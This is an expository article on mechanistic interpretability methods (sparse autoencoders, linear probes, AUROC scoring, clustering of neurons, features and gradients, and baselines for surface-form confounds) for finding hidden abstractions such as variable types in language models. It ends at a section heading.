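# Finding hidden abstractions in language models with clustering, probes and ablation

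## What it means for a model to track a hidden abstraction

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. A good prediction often depends on a property that no single word shows, such as the type of a variable in a program, the state the program has reached, or the truth of a statement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, investigate whether a model computes such properties while producing its output or relies on cues that usually accompany them. They group parts of the network that act together, train small classifiers on the network's internal numbers, and alter those numbers to see whether the output changes.

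Take three short Python programs:

```python
age = 41
older = age + 1
```

```python
letters = len("whale")
twice = letters * 2
```

```python
count = "forty"
loud = count.upper()
```

The variables `age` and `letters` have different names and values, but both hold integers (whole numbers). The variable `count` holds a string (text), although its name suggests a number. The surface form is everything a reader can see directly, including names, digits, quotation marks and line length. The type is a hidden abstraction, a property that inputs with different surface forms can share.

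Python's rules determine the type from the text as a whole, but simple cues can give the wrong answer. Someone who took quotation marks after the equals sign to mean "string" would get `letters` wrong, and someone who took counting words to mean "integer" would get `count` wrong. Both shortcuts would work rather well on ordinary code, because programmers mostly choose sensible names. A model that had learned only these shortcuts would therefore look much like one that works out types, until somebody tested it on code like the `count` program.

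### Where a property could sit inside the network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture that most later work adopts: each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's step as

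$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention output has been added. Attention (Attn) moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. The formula omits a rescaling step. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

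The order of the tokens also matters, because in a model that predicts text from left to right, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. At the first `count`, at the start of the program, the value `"forty"` has not yet appeared, so any type signal there can come only from the name. At the second `count`, one line down, attention can bring in information from the value. A researcher who looks for the type at the first `count` would therefore find only a guess based on the name, even if the model identifies types well at later tokens.

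An activation is any number or vector that the model computes internally. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, with one activation value per token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept such as "integer" or "string". *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 research post from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior.

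So researchers look for directions in activation space instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each property corresponds to a direction $v$, and the product $v^\top h$, which measures how far the activation $h$ extends along $v$, gives the strength of the property for that input. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which the model's representation is nonlinear or spreads over several dimensions. Their definition of a feature also requires it to be causally relevant to its concept. Causal relevance still needs testing, so it is safer to define a feature as a direction that someone takes to represent one property, whether or not it coincides with a neuron.

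Under the superposition hypothesis, a model may represent far more features than it has dimensions. A flat plane shows how this could work. It has room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the other two read −0.5, which a network can clip to zero without losing anything. If two are active with strength 1, they interfere, and each reads only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only when few features are active at once. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, though Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

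### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few features each, a second network can try to recover those features from the activations alone. That network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe, it takes in an activation vector $x$ and computes a list of coefficients $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $M$ and $b$ are learned. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary features, $\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$, where the features $f_i$ are the rows of $M$. The dictionary is usually larger than the activation: for the 512 numbers in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, a ratio of two would give 1,024 features. Training minimises

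$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The penalty $\lVert c \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and the constant $\alpha$ controls how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues hold every feature vector at a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by halving the coefficients and doubling the vectors' lengths.

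Ideally, the penalty would apply to the number of active features, but that count changes in jumps, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has no slope to follow. The substitute penalty shrinks the feature strengths. Suppose an activation of length $s$ lies exactly along one feature of length 1, and the autoencoder gives that feature strength $c$. The loss is then $(s - c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is smallest at $c = s - \alpha/2$. The autoencoder therefore understates the feature's strength by $\alpha/2$, and it leaves out a feature weaker than that. Barez and colleagues discuss this shrinkage and several designs that avoid it.

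The loss used to train an SAE has no term for meaning, so an SAE can learn a clean feature for a property that isn't hidden. People, or another language model, have to name each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is active, and the name may describe surface form. For example, one feature in the dictionary of Cunningham and colleagues is described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'".

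### Scoring a signal

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. Many probes give each example a score, and so does a single feature. Researchers often judge these scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. R-bloggers (2018), a site for users of the programming language R, computes it by comparing every positive example with every negative one, counting the pairs in which the positive example scores higher, counting ties as half, and dividing by the total number of pairs.

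Suppose a probe for "integer" gives these scores to the three variables above and to one more, `city = "Oslo"`:

| Variable | Type | Score for "integer" |
|---|---|---|
| `age` | integer | 0.9 |
| `letters` | integer | 0.4 |
| `count` | string | 0.6 |
| `city` | string | 0.2 |

`age` scores higher than both strings, and `letters` scores higher than `city` but lower than `count`. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking tends to be reversed.

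AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With a cut-off at 0.5, this probe would misclassify both `letters` and `count` and reach an accuracy of 50 per cent, although its ranking is clearly better than chance. A probe that relies on names and quotation marks can also get a fairly high AUROC on a mixed test set while ranking all the hard cases in the wrong order. On `letters` and `count` alone, the two variables with misleading surface cues, the AUROC is 0.

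### Four claims in one

The sentence "the model tracks X" packs together four claims:

1. X is decodable: a probe can predict it from the activations.
2. The signal survives changes of surface form.
3. The model uses the signal.
4. When the signal is wrong, the model errs accordingly.

Three of these requirements come from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria of information, use and misrepresentation as building blocks for a theory, without insisting that they are necessary and sufficient. The requirement about surface form is an addition to Harding's list.

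**Decodability.** Harding's information criterion calls for a probe that succeeds on inputs outside its training set. The underlying quantity is the mutual information between the property $Z$ and the activation $h$,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

which is the uncertainty about $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows $h$. The probe's expected error, in the form of cross-entropy loss, can never be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with a low loss guarantees that the activations carry a certain amount of information. But this is a low bar. An activation that merely preserved the whole text of a program would carry complete information about its types, and a powerful enough probe could work them out by itself. Harding therefore favours simple probes, linear ones for example, as stand-ins for what later layers could plausibly read. Researchers also compare a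 probe with one that they train on random labels, and call the difference in accuracy selectivity.

New inputs are a weaker test of a probe if they come from the same source as its training data. If nearly every integer in a collection of programs has a name like `count` or `age`, a probe that has learned to rely on names will also pass on the held-out programs. A better test changes one thing at a time. Renaming `age` to `banana` should leave the probe's output at "integer", while putting quotation marks around the `41` should change it to "string". Programs like the one with `count` are a stronger test because their cues suggest the wrong type.

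Closely related requirements appear in the literature. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires a representation to enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists under small changes in the surrounding conditions. Barez and colleagues propose a measure of paraphrase consistency, which equals 1 when an intervention on a component has the same effect on every rewording of an input. Yetman's condition concerns what the model does, and the paraphrase measure concerns the effect of an intervention. The requirement here concerns the signal itself, so one can check it before knowing whether the model uses the signal.

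The residual stream can contain information that no later layer uses. To test whether a model uses information about a property X, Harding describes an ideal intervention that makes the activation less informative about X, according to every plausible probe for X, and leaves what probes read about other properties roughly unchanged. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives 99 per cent of the probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If a researcher removes the information about singular and plural, an even split between the two verbs would be good evidence of use. A switch to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would not, even if the output had become worse, because the singular verb would still get 99 per cent of the probability.

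Experimenters cannot hold every other property fixed in practice, so they control for the most likely alternative explanations. For `count`, the obvious alternative is that the model is tracking the name. An intervention that erased the name along with the type would therefore be weak evidence about types. Where two properties always occur together in the training data, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

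We want a signal to be capable of error because of an old puzzle about what signals mean. Suppose some direction is active for every integer and also for `count = "forty"`. We could call it an integer signal that is wrong about `count`, or we could equally call it a signal for "integer, or string with a counting name" that is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation has to deal with it.

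The model's mistakes help to decide between the two readings. If the rest of the network uses the direction to represent "integer", the model should go on to treat `count` as a number, perhaps by writing `count + 1`, which crashes when `count` is a string. Harding adds a sharper test. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the cause, shifting the activation towards "noun" and changing nothing else should make the model rate the sentence as more acceptable. If the rating doesn't change, the mistake probably came from somewhere else. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a small network that compares faces. When an internal variable marks two different expressions as the same, that false match helps to explain the wrong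 label at the output.

Yetman does not include misrepresentation among the conditions for representation, and argues against tying representation to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. This is a fair objection to any test that counts only correct outputs. It does not apply to the requirement about errors, which is only that the model's output follow the signal when the signal is wrong, as the traveller's wrong turns follow the map.

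The methods differ in which of these four claims they can test. Clustering groups neurons or features that respond to the same inputs. It can suggest abstractions that nobody thought to label, but it doesn't test any of the claims. Probing can show that X is decodable and, on test data where the usual cues no longer predict X, that the signal persists when the surface form changes. Intervention by ablation, activation patching or steering can show that the model uses the signal and that correcting a wrong signal changes the output.

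## Clustering neurons and features that act together

To probe a model for types, somebody must first suspect that the model represents them and label examples. Clustering requires neither the guess nor the labels. An algorithm groups parts of the model or its inputs, and a person then reads examples from each group and tries to work out what they share.

The researcher has to choose what to group (neurons, SAE features, activations for individual words, or gradients), how to measure similarity, and which clustering algorithm to use. The similarity measure often matters most. For example, a program might contain the lines `letters = len("whale")`, `count = "forty"` and `age = 41`. A measure based on punctuation would group `letters` with `count`, because both lines contain quotation marks. A measure based on the operations Python allows on each variable would group `letters` with `age`, because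 both are integers. Both groupings are correct by their own measures, but only the second reflects the variables' types.

### Grouping words by their activations

The most direct approach is to group the activation vectors. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did this with BERT, an older language model that reads a sentence in both directions at once. They ran 250,000 sentences of news text through the model and kept about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. Each occurrence has its own vector, even when the word is the same.

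The algorithm starts with each vector in its own group. It then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups, until 1,000 groups remain. The order of the mergers forms a tree that shows which groups are neighbours.

Three annotators looked at 279 of the 1,000 groups from BERT's last layer and judged 243 of them, or 87.1 per cent, to be meaningful. The standard was fairly low, since any linguistic relation counted, including a shared suffix or a hyphen. But some groups reflect more than spelling. Decimal numbers such as 9.6 and 2.4 fell into two neighbouring groups, one for percentages and one for sums of money. The words beside each number, usually "percent" or "million dollars", can explain the split, but the number alone cannot, because the same digits can appear in both groups.

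Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 groups with ready-made categories, and counted a match when a category covered at least 90 per cent of a group's words. About 30 per cent of the groups matched a part of speech, and 23 per cent matched a pattern of capital letters, which is purely a surface feature. No other category matched more than 10 per cent. The part-of-speech labels came from a tagger built on BERT, which may have made matches more likely.

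The reason to use this method is that it can find groups that match no existing category. One such group combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline that didn't mention women and was about welfare staff who had uncovered errors in disability benefits. Few people would have thought to train a probe for this association.

### Features that turn up in the same passages

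Sparse autoencoders also make it possible to group a model's features by when they are active. Li, Michaud and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025). They used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 12. On average, 41 of these features are active at any one token.

The researchers passed 50,000 documents through the model and cut each into blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document. For each block, they recorded only whether each feature's strength exceeded 1 at least once. They counted two features as co-occurring if both exceeded 1 in the same block, even 200 tokens apart.

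Raw counts of co-occurrence would favour features that are active nearly everywhere. The phi coefficient corrects for this. Let $p$ be the number of blocks in which both features are active, $q$ the number in which only the first is, $r$ the number in which only the second is, and $s$ the number in which neither is. Then

$$\phi = \frac{ps - qr}{\sqrt{(p+q)(r+s)(p+r)(q+s)}}$$

The first bracket under the root, $p+q$, is the number of blocks in which the first feature is active, and the other three are totals of the same kind.

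Suppose features A and B are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks:

| | B active | B inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A active | 60 | 40 |
| A inactive | 40 | 860 |

If A and B were unrelated, they would share about 10 blocks. They share 60, and $\phi = (60 \times 860 - 40 \times 40)/90{,}000 \approx 0.56$. A feature C that is active in 900 of the 1,000 blocks, including 90 of A's 100, overlaps with A exactly as much as chance predicts, so $\phi$ is 0. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared blocks by the number of blocks for the rarer feature, is 0.9 for A and C but 0.6 for A and B. It therefore ranks C above B as a partner for A, although C carries no information about when A is active.

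Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which treats the features as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar features. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of link strengths to divide the network into a chosen number of pieces, cutting weak links where possible. With two pieces, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose piece split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

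So far the method has grouped features only by when they are active, so their directions in activation space can be used to test whether features that occur together also point in similar directions. Li and colleagues clustered the features again, this time by the angles between their directions, and found that the two clusterings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did with shuffled labels. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's original cluster from its direction. Its accuracy on held-out features was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions.

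These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the match is. With 16,000 features, even a loose match would lie many standard deviations from random. The null hypothesis, that features' directions are unrelated to when the features are active, is also easy to reject. Features that point in similar directions tend to respond to the same activation vectors, so some match is expected whatever the features represent.

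The split is also visible in the text itself. Anyone can tell Python from parliamentary debate by the brackets, and grouping by word counts alone might well find the same division. Li and colleagues named each piece after the kinds of document that activated it most, and those kinds are the labels of the collections the documents came from.

The 256-token block length also limits what this method can find. A block of Python that long nearly always contains both integers and strings, so a feature for "integer" and a feature for "string" would be active in almost the same blocks, get a high phi, and end up in the same group. Separating them would require counting co-occurrence at single tokens.

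### How word length hid a pattern

Clustering can also miss a pattern that exists. Li and colleagues looked for parallel relations between words. If a model had one direction for "capital of", the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" would be parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". They clustered the differences between pairs of vectors, expecting one cluster per relation. In their first search among SAE features, they found mostly noise.

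To find out why, they examined the model's activations at layer 0, the earliest point in the residual stream, for pairs of words with known relations. The largest source of variation among the differences between paired words' activations was the length of the words' last tokens. A toy example with two coordinates, one for length in letters and one for meaning, shows the problem. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", and "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". If "capital of" adds 2 to the meaning coordinate, the steps from country to capital are $(-1, 2)$ and $(-7, 2)$. Their cosine similarity is only about 0.68, even though both steps make the same change in meaning.

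Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions along which groups differ a lot and members of the same group differ little. The parallelograms then became much cleaner and the clusters tighter. However, the method needs labels for which pairs belong to which relation, so the tighter clusters are partly a result of its design. The finding about length doesn't depend on those labels, and it means that a failed clustering is weak evidence that an abstraction is missing, because a strong surface property may be hiding it.

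### Grouping neurons and inputs together

If we look for the neurons that are active on programming questions, we have already assumed that programming is one of the model's categories. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* by sorting neurons and inputs at the same time. They look for $K$ modules, each with a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of inputs $S_k$ on which those neurons are unusually active.

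For each neuron and each input, they average the size of the neuron's activation over all tokens and rescale the result against that neuron's own average, so a high value means high for that neuron. The score for a whole partition $F$ is the product

$$\mathcal{L}(F) = \xi(F)\cdot B(F), \qquad B(F) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

where $\xi(F)$ is the average activation over all neuron–input pairs that share a module. The factor $B(F)$ penalises lopsided partitions. With four neurons, four inputs and two modules, an even split gives two blocks of $2 \times 2$ and $B = 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4$. A split into $3 \times 3$ and $1 \times 1$ gives $B = 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8$, so it would need more than twice the average activation to win. Without this factor, the best score might go to one huge module and several tiny ones.

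There are too many partitions to try them all, so the algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering and improves it. It holds the input assignments fixed and goes through the neurons one by one, moving each to the module that raises the score most. Then it holds the neuron assignments fixed and does the same with the inputs. It repeats both steps until nothing moves. This finds a good partition, though not necessarily the best one.

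Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 8,400 prompts from seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. With the largest model divided into ten modules, the method scored 25.2 million, against 16.9 million for the best of five standard clustering methods. The score measures the method's own objective, which the standard methods aren't designed to maximise, so the comparison mostly shows that the search works.

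A fairer comparison is to train a linear classifier to predict each prompt's category from ten numbers, the prompt's average activation in each of the ten neuron groups. On held-out prompts, the new method reached 75.4 per cent accuracy and the best standard method 73.4 per cent, a gap of only two percentage points even though the new method's score in the earlier comparison was 50 per cent higher. With five groups the gap was wider, 60.0 against 52.5 per cent. The comparison includes only clustering methods, so it doesn't show how well ten random groups of neurons would have done.

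The word "decoupled" in the title could also mislead. The method assigns each neuron to exactly one module, so the modules cannot overlap, regardless of the model's internal structure. Some modules also seem to follow surface form. Yu and colleagues gave another language model the prompts that activated each module most strongly and asked what they had in common. In a run with five modules, the answers included algorithmic programming and creative writing, but also short, direct queries and text in languages other than English.

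Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a similarity measure that better reflects a neuron's effect on the model's answer. They wrote pairs of prompts that match in length and format but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that neuron. The product estimates how much the answer would shift if the neuron's activation on one prompt were replaced with its activation on the other. A neuron that responds equally to both prompts, say because both contain digits, scores zero however active it is.

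Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. When they clustered the tasks by this overlap, the groups largely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the altered prompts. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains.

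Shared subject matter could still explain part of this, because social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues report two findings against this explanation. GPT-2, an early model that handles such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else. The overlap between neurons also remained informative about the domains after they controlled for how similar the prompts were in meaning. This is better evidence than activity alone, but it concerns broad domains and reveals little about any single property, such as a variable's type.

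Clustering larger units has given different results. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) divided three models of the Llama 2 family into modules of weights and linked the modules to skills through the datasets that depend on them. The resulting communities of modules did not match predefined cognitive functions. Retraining only the modules tied to a skill gave no clear gain in accuracy over retraining the same number of random modules.

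The two results may be compatible. In the models that Han and colleagues studied, the sets of neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, though the sets overlapped little. A module that covers much of a layer would therefore contain neurons from several domains, and grouping such modules could not separate those neurons by domain.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

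An earlier method leaves neurons and features aside and groups the model's predictions by the parameters they rely on. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, were looking for the separate skills that a language model might consist of. For a token $y$ that follows the context $x$, they computed the gradient

$$g = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

a list with one number per parameter, which gives the effect of a small change in that parameter on the model's loss for this token. If two predictions depend on the same machinery inside the model, nudging that machinery should affect both, and their gradients should point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, compared the angles between them, and applied spectral clustering.

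The researchers used the smallest model of the Pythia family, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, and 10,000 tokens that it predicted with more than about 90 per cent probability. They left out the gradients for the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, because these gradients might reflect the input and output more than the computation between them. They also dropped cases that the model could solve by copying a phrase from earlier in the text.

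Most of the 400 clusters involve predicting the same token, though usually for a consistent reason. One exception, which is about as close as the method comes to finding a hidden abstraction, is a cluster of passages where the model has to continue a number sequence by adding one. The correct token differs from passage to passage, and the passages need not share any words. They all contain numbers, but that surface cue alone isn't enough to predict which number comes next.

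Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on a small network trained on 500 artificial subtasks, where they knew which subtask each example belonged to. Gradients from the same subtask were on average more alike than gradients from different ones. When applied to language, the method places each prediction in a single cluster, which assumes that the prediction depends on only one skill. They call that assumption unlikely, and describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

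Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address the problem that a single prediction can depend on several skills. They track the loss on each token throughout training and split every change in it into parts, one for each of several directions in which the weights moved. They then cluster the tokens separately for each direction, so a token can belong to different groups along different directions.

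Kangaslahti and colleagues mainly test their method on the addition of three-digit numbers. In 347 + 285, the tens digit of the answer is 3, because 4 + 8 is 12 and the units column carries a 1. Whether a column receives a carry is a good example of a hidden abstraction, because it depends on digits in other columns and no character shows it. When they clustered plain loss curves, they recovered each digit's position in the answer, but only 51 per cent of the tokens in the cluster with the highest share of carries involved one. When they split the loss by direction, that figure rose to 97 per cent.

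Both figures are for the best cluster. The second comes from clustering along many directions, which gives more clusters to pick from and so tends to raise the figure. But one of the top two directions already gave a cluster with 90 per cent carries, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain the difference. The model had only 9 million parameters. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the clusters followed grammatical constructions, and their labels came largely from parts of speech and nearby words.

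### Variables that take several features

The methods so far treat a group as a set of things that do roughly the same job. Some properties have many values, however, and then a group may have to do one job together. The day of the week has seven values, and Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. A natural way to represent this is a circle. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $d$ at

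$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

Tuesday then lies at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78). The two coordinates make sense only together. A researcher who found only the first direction would see a feature with the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, and might well discard it.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) credit the discovery of the weekday circle to Engels and colleagues (2024) and report finding such a circle at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They call such a curve or surface a concept manifold, and found others for colours, temperatures, ages and years. When they moved the model's activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the related outputs shifted smoothly. So the model does use these positions, but it may not use the circle,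 because a smooth shift between two neighbouring days would also occur if each day had its own direction.

Sparse autoencoders tend to split such a shape into pieces, with different features active in different regions. Some of these pieces depend on how the input is written. When the inputs were years, most of the autoencoders had features that were active on every tenth year, those with a particular last digit. Such a feature responds equally to 1987 and 2007, which are twenty years apart but end in the same digit.

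Pieces of one circle are also awkward to cluster. A feature for Monday and a feature for Friday need not point in similar directions, and they are rarely active at the same token. Two features that are each active at 100 of 1,000 tokens, and never together, have a phi of −0.11, so a method that groups features with high phi would keep them apart. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such avoidance is itself a sign that two features belong together. They fit a model from statistical physics, the Ising model, to the pattern of active and inactive features:

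$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. $h_i$ accounts for how common the feature is, and $J_{ij}$ for how much features $i$ and $j$ still tend to be active together or separately after the model has allowed for all the others. Features with a strong $J$, positive or negative, go into the same group.

This measure was tested on nine features, three from each of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperatures). It separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure based on how often one feature is active when another is. The angle between feature directions did not separate them. The test was small, and Bhalla and colleagues call the recovery of manifolds from SAE features unreliable. But a search without labels found temperature, colour and political bias again. It also found a new candidate,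 a group that seems to encode how uncertain a scientific measurement is, though this remains a hypothesis.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for groups of features that together represent the probabilities a model gives to several possibilities. For example, a model might give a text a 0.6 probability of being a recipe, 0.3 of being a laboratory protocol and 0.1 of being a fairy tale. Because these three probabilities add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle with a corner for each possibility. Earlier work had found such shapes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known hidden states. Levinson asked whether Gemma-2-9B has them for ordinary text.

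Levinson grouped the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for layer 20 by whether their directions lie in a shared low-dimensional space. He then fitted triangles and similar shapes to the groups and kept 13 candidates. Three unrelated features that each cover one corner would also produce a triangle, so he tested whether the position inside it predicts the next token better than any single feature in the group, as it should if the model represents a mixture. Five candidates passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and two of them passed in both places. For comparison, he also put features into random groups. Three of these groups looked enough like triangles to be tested, and none passed.

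The comparison used only three random groups as controls. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all three random groups would still fail about 29 per cent of the time, given that five of the 16 groups passed. The advantage within each successful group is statistically clear, but the contrast between real and random groups is weaker than the count of five to none suggests. One of the two groups that passed in both places was among the hardest to interpret, with corners that roughly matched content words, function words and specialised vocabulary.

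Levinson also tried to steer the model towards particular corners and checked whether the text it then wrote fitted the corner's description. The scores of most real groups overlapped with those of the random groups. Only one group both passed the prediction test and responded to steering. It had the highest steering score, 0.419, compared with 0.358 for the best random group. Its corners appear to represent third-, first- and second-person text. A language model used as a judge could hardly recognise text matching the second-person corner, even without steering. Levinson does not regard the belief interpretation as confirmed and allows that correlated surface features might explain the triangles. That explanation is plausible for this group, because English marks grammatical person with words such as "I", "you" and "she".

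## Checking whether a cluster reflects meaning or shared vocabulary

People or language models name a feature or a cluster by reading example passages. These passages often share words, a topic or a format as well as a meaning, so several labels fit them equally well, and it is tempting to choose the most interesting one.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature whose automatic label was a grammatical category, "third-person singular verbs". When the researchers generated new texts from the label, the feature stayed inactive. It actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, the label fitted the passages it came from and failed only on new ones.

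Liu and Deng (2026) also object, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, that such a label summarises the text around a feature's activity but doesn't specify how suppressing the feature would change the model's computation. Only an intervention can show that. It is easier to check whether the members of a cluster share a meaning or just a vocabulary. Researchers can compare the cluster with word counts, reworded texts and untrained networks.

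### Clustering by token counts alone

If word counts produce the same clusters as the model's activations, the clusters are not evidence that the model represents anything beyond words. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, made this comparison for 2,048 SAE features from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. They ran the model on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text in 13 styles, including code, web addresses, e-mail headers and several languages. For each feature, they kept the 30 most frequent tokens near its strong activations.

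The baseline, a token histogram, describes each feature by the counts of those 30 tokens and treats two features as similar if their counts are similar. The researchers' own method builds a graph for each feature, linking two tokens if they appear together near the feature's activations at least three times. It then compares the graphs with a variant of the Weisfeiler–Lehman method, which gives each token a number based on how often it occurs with the others and averages it with the numbers of the tokens linked to it, in three rounds. Two graphs are similar if their final collections of numbers are similar. The comparison ignores which tokens are in the graphs, so the method could in principle group features that have different words but the same pattern of links.

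The researchers labelled each feature symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, according to the characters in its top tokens. They then scored the clusters by purity, which is the share of features that carry the most common label in their cluster.

| Clustering based on | Overall purity | Purity of mostly alphabetic clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Token histograms | 0.854 | 0.749 |
| Graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
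| Feature directions | 0.754 | no such cluster |

The graph method's purity of 0.760 is only slightly better than putting all 2,048 features into one cluster. That would give a purity of 0.754, because about 75.4 per cent of the features are symbolic. The difference is about a dozen features.

The links added one cluster of 161 features, just over half of them alphabetic, that a comparison of feature directions missed. The cluster disappeared when the researchers removed the links, so it depends on which tokens occur together. But the token histograms found purer alphabetic clusters without any links, so by purity the graph adds nothing to the histograms, though it does add something to feature directions. The graph clusters differ a good deal from the histogram clusters (the adjusted Rand index is only 0.21), so they may reflect some other pattern, but purity doesn't measure whether that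 pattern means anything.

The comparison favours the histogram, because the labels come from the same top tokens that the histogram counts. The labels also describe surface form, so a clustering that grouped features perfectly by variable type might score badly. It would be better to take the labels from another source, such as the types recorded while running a program, but the histogram is still needed as a baseline. Words also carry meaning, so a match with word counts doesn't prove that a model represents only words. Testing that requires texts that use the same words with different meanings, or different words with the same meaning.

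### Inserting the words without the meaning

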